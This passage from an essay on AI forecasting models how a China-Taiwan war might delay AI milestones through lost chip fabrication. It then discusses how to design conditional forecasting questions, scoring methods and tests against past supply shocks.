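| Chance that war comes first | 10% to 38% | 1.4 | 1.7 to 6.5 |
| Length of the longest pause | 3 to 10 years | 1.1 to 2.2 | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| Weight on the longest pause | 10% to 40% | 1.1 to 2.0 | 2.7 to 4.9 |
| Algorithmic progress during the pause | f = 1 to f = 0 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 2.4 to 4.4 |
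| State response | Merger (2.5 times the compute) to loss of half the leader's compute | 1.1 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 4.1 |
| Compute growth after the two longer pauses | 6.3-fold to twofold a year | 1.3 to 1.8 | 3.1 to 4.3 |
| Normal algorithmic progress | Tenfold to 2.1-fold a year | 1.3 to 1.5 | 3.1 to 3.7 |
| Effective compute still needed | 1 to 5 factors of ten | 1.3 to 1.4 | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| Normal compute growth | 2.5-fold to fivefold a year | 1.3 to 1.5 | 3.2 to 3.5 |

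The overall forecast depends most on the chance of war. A forecast that assumes war depends most on how likely the worst case is, in which Taiwan loses its fabs, and on how long the industry would need to replace them. The usual disagreements about AI progress have little effect on the wartime delay. Whether methods normally improve twofold or tenfold a year changes it by about three months, though it would change the peacetime date by much more.

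These rankings depend on the ranges, which are also judgements. The row for algorithmic progress runs from a complete halt to full speed, but over the range the evidence supports, 0.3 to 0.6, the mean delay falls only from 1.6 to 1.3 years. By contrast, extending the longest pause to the 15 years that Schneider and Prasad suggested for the chip industry would raise the mean delay to 2.5 years. Even with a 15-year pause, the milestone would be about nine years late, because better methods alone would get developers there after 12 years.

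Several inputs could also be wrong at once. The overall forecast moves by a year if the chance of war is 38 per cent, the longest pause has a 40 per cent weight and there is no algorithmic progress. It moves by only one month if the chance of war and the weight on the longest pause are both 10 per cent and there is full algorithmic progress.

Every row of the table models a single American developer. If a Chinese developer were nine months behind and the war did not slow it at all, the war would delay the first arrival by an average of 0.6 years instead of 1.4. This is a limiting case, but the change is larger than most rows of the table produce, so the full model needs a separate compute stock for each country.

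Publishing the calculation would let readers who reject its inputs use their own. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests borrowing another forecaster's structure and entering one's own probabilities. But people may divide up the problem differently. A chip engineer might prefer to estimate wafers and yields, while an AI researcher with no view on either might estimate how many experiments a laboratory could still run.

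### How to ask about the date

The most direct way to get a date conditioned on war is to ask forecasters paired questions. For the first, they might assume that a blockade begins by the end of 2028 and that no automated coder exists by then, and estimate when one will. For the second, they would assume that neither a blockade nor an invasion begins by the end of 2028, and that there is still no automated coder. Both questions need the same definition of the milestone, and the answers should be full distributions, since much of the effect is in the tail.

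Invasions need a separate pair of questions, because a single question about "war" would average the half-year pause with the five-year one and describe neither. The levels of conflict also have very different probabilities. In April 2026, Manifold traders put the chance of a full-scale invasion before 2030 at about 35 per cent, while a commenter on the market said that the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro put the chance of some use of force within five years at nearly 100 per cent. On her reported estimate, an AI forecast conditional on "some use of force" would be close to an unconditional one.

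Even a carefully worded question can be hard to resolve when the facts are in dispute. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked professional forecasters whether, before 2028, Chinese troops would enter another country's territory or cross a line of control and fight a clash that killed at least five people. The median forecast was 27 per cent. To find a base rate, the forecasters had to decide whether the deadly clash between Chinese and Indian soldiers in 2020 would have qualified. They debated this at length because public information didn't show exactly where the clash took place.

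A blockade question would have the same problem if it depended on which side fired first or what a ship's captain intended. It would be easier to settle if it depended on trade, for example on whether cargo ship arrivals at Taiwan's main ports stayed below half their usual number for 30 days in a row while Chinese forces were turning ships away.

Platforms should open these questions well before a crisis. According to *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, forecasters first predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine only about five months before it happened. The questions would fit naturally in Metaculus' *The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024), a question series on US-China tensions, nuclear risk and the supply of AI chips that Metaculus wrote with advice from specialists in nuclear security and AI governance.

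### What the pairs can't show

The series already contains conditional pairs, and the answers can be hard to interpret. In one, 19 Metaculus forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance of an invasion if China disavows force against Taiwan and 41 per cent if it doesn't. A government that gave up the threat of force would probably have decided against invading already, so the promise would mostly be evidence of that decision and would not necessarily cut the risk by 31 points itself.

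Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random, but nobody can randomize whether China blockades Taiwan. A partial remedy is to add a third question, in which the blockade results from an accident at sea. The gap between the date forecasters give in that case and their peacetime date should be closer to the causal effect. Forecasters could also state how advanced they expect AI to be when the war begins, which would show how much of the gap existed before the war.

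People also put little effort into questions that will probably never count. A commenter on *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* describes a trader who thinks a price of 10 per cent should be 5 per cent, but who has no reason to correct it if they expect the market to cancel every bet. Some questions in the Taiwan series also drew few forecasters. Twelve Metaculus forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that TSMC would lose a large number of wafers to an attack if China launched a cyberattack on Taiwan's power grid, and a 1.1 per cent chance if it did not. Another pair of conditional questions, about American companies on a Chinese blacklist, had only two forecasters when its condition came true and Metaculus annulled the other branch.

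*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a way to reward forecasts of whether scientific studies will replicate when only a few of them will be repeated. The organisers choose those few at random and multiply the payouts on them. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of selection, a correct forecast on a selected study pays 20 times as much, so forecasters have as much reason to work on each study as if all of them were repeated. The organisers can calculate the multiplier because they set the 5 per cent themselves. This would not work for forecasts conditioned on war, because no one sets or even knows the chance of a war.

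*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters try to predict each other's judgements. The organisers can score the answers immediately, whatever happens in Taiwan, and could also ask about the causal effect of a war on AI timelines, which nobody will ever observe. But the method can't reveal a mistake that all the forecasters share. If they all underestimate how long it takes to train fab engineers, they will agree and score well.

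### Questions with answers in the next few years

Forecasters can find out whether they were right about the middle links in the chain, because each question below should be answered within about three years, with or without a war.

| Link | Possible question | Answer due |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving share | What fraction of AI accelerators shipped in 2028 will companies have both fabricated and packaged outside Taiwan? | 2029 |
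| Length of the pause | How many months will Amkor's Arizona plant take to go from first production to planned volume? | About 2029 |
| Compute stock by country | How many H100 equivalents will Huawei produce in 2027? | 2028 |
| Training and use | What share of a leading laboratory's compute will go to final training runs in 2027? | 2028, if the laboratory reveals it |
| Algorithmic progress | How much will the best model trained with a fixed amount of compute improve in a year? | A year after the question opens |
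| State response | Will the American government order any company to give up AI chips before 2029? | 2029 |

The question on algorithmic progress would give only an upper limit on the wartime rate, because researchers would still be getting more chips for experiments during the year. A better test would follow a laboratory whose total compute had stopped growing.

Some existing forecasting questions cover part of what a war model needs. In about 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 28 per cent chance that attack or sabotage would make TSMC lose 10,000 wafers in a month before mid-2027, 16 per cent for 30,000 in a month, and 14 per cent for 300,000 in a year. TSMC's advanced fabs make about 3 million wafers a year, so even the loss of 300,000 would leave most AI chip production intact. A war model needs the probabilities of losing half and nine tenths of output. Metaculus (2025) asked where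 Taiwan's stock index would stand at the end of 2026 if China invaded that year, and the median forecast was 16,300. That might help to estimate a recession, but shares can fall by the same amount whether investors expect the fabs to be shut for a month or lost permanently.

Long-range questions can also hide a shortage in the early years. In the Manifold market on chip prices ten years after an invasion, traders put 29 per cent on a dollar buying more than eight times as much computing power as before. Someone who expects that could also expect a severe shortage in the first few years. *Long list of AI questions* proposes shorter intervals, which would reveal that expectation.

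Research suggests that interviewing specialists helps find better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three skilled general forecasters which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the risk. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from two forecasting platforms. The sample was small and the work was laborious, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. For a war over Taiwan, the people to interview would include packaging engineers and shipping insurers as well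 as AI researchers.

Their measure of informativeness depends on both how much an event would change a forecast and how likely the event is. In the small model above, learning whether a war will come first would change the expected delay by an average of 5.5 months. Learning only whether the five-year pause will happen would change it by an average of 3.4 months. That average is smaller because, although learning that the pause will happen could add more than three years to the expected delay, the chance of that outcome is only 1 in 25.

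Secrecy also complicates questions about governments and laboratories. Wehsener and colleagues asked whether the United States and China would build neural networks into their nuclear command systems by 2028, and allowed ten more years for the public to find out. One forecaster put the chance of this happening at 60 per cent for the United States and 70 per cent for China, but the chance of the public learning of it, if it happened, at 35 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. The chance of a "yes" answer was therefore 21 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China, even though the forecaster thought China more likely to do it. A secret wartime AI project would distort the answers in the same way. Forecasters should give separate probabilities for the milestone and for its disclosure, and a question about 2030 should stay open well past that year.

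Financial prices can also help estimate a war's effects. Before the Iraq war, traders could buy a contract that paid out only if Saddam Hussein lost power, and the price of oil rose and fell with the contract's price. *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* concluded from this that a war would raise oil prices by about $10 a barrel. It also used oil futures to conclude that prices would return to normal within about a year and a half. A forecaster could compare the daily price of a contract that pays out if China invades Taiwan with the price of renting AI chips. This would show how severe a shortage traders expected, though a tense week in the Taiwan Strait could move both prices for other reasons. Forecasts of AI dates probably change too slowly for this method to work on them directly.

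### Testing the model on past shocks

Past disruptions can test the supply side of the model. A modeller would enter only what the public knew on the day of the shock, record the predicted loss and recovery time, and compare them with what happened. The winter storm that shut Samsung's Texas fab in 2021 and the Renesas fire a month later would test the predicted restart times, since the actual ones were six weeks and about three months. The 2026 war in Iran would test how the model treats energy and helium, and a good model should have predicted almost no effect on TSMC. Some cases should be kept out of the model until the test, because a modeller who had tuned the restart times to these accidents would learn nothing from testing against them.

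These shocks were small and mostly brief, so a model could predict all of them correctly and still be wrong about the loss of Taiwan. The wartime rubber programme differs from chipmaking but is closer in scale to that loss, and forecasters could use it to test their assumptions about rebuilding.

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of how much AI progress depends on compute. They have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips for several years, yet the gap with American developers was small in 2025. That suggests methods can keep improving during a shortage. But Chinese developers still received some new chips and could learn from published American work, so a model that matched their record exactly would probably underestimate the delay a war would cause for the leading developers.
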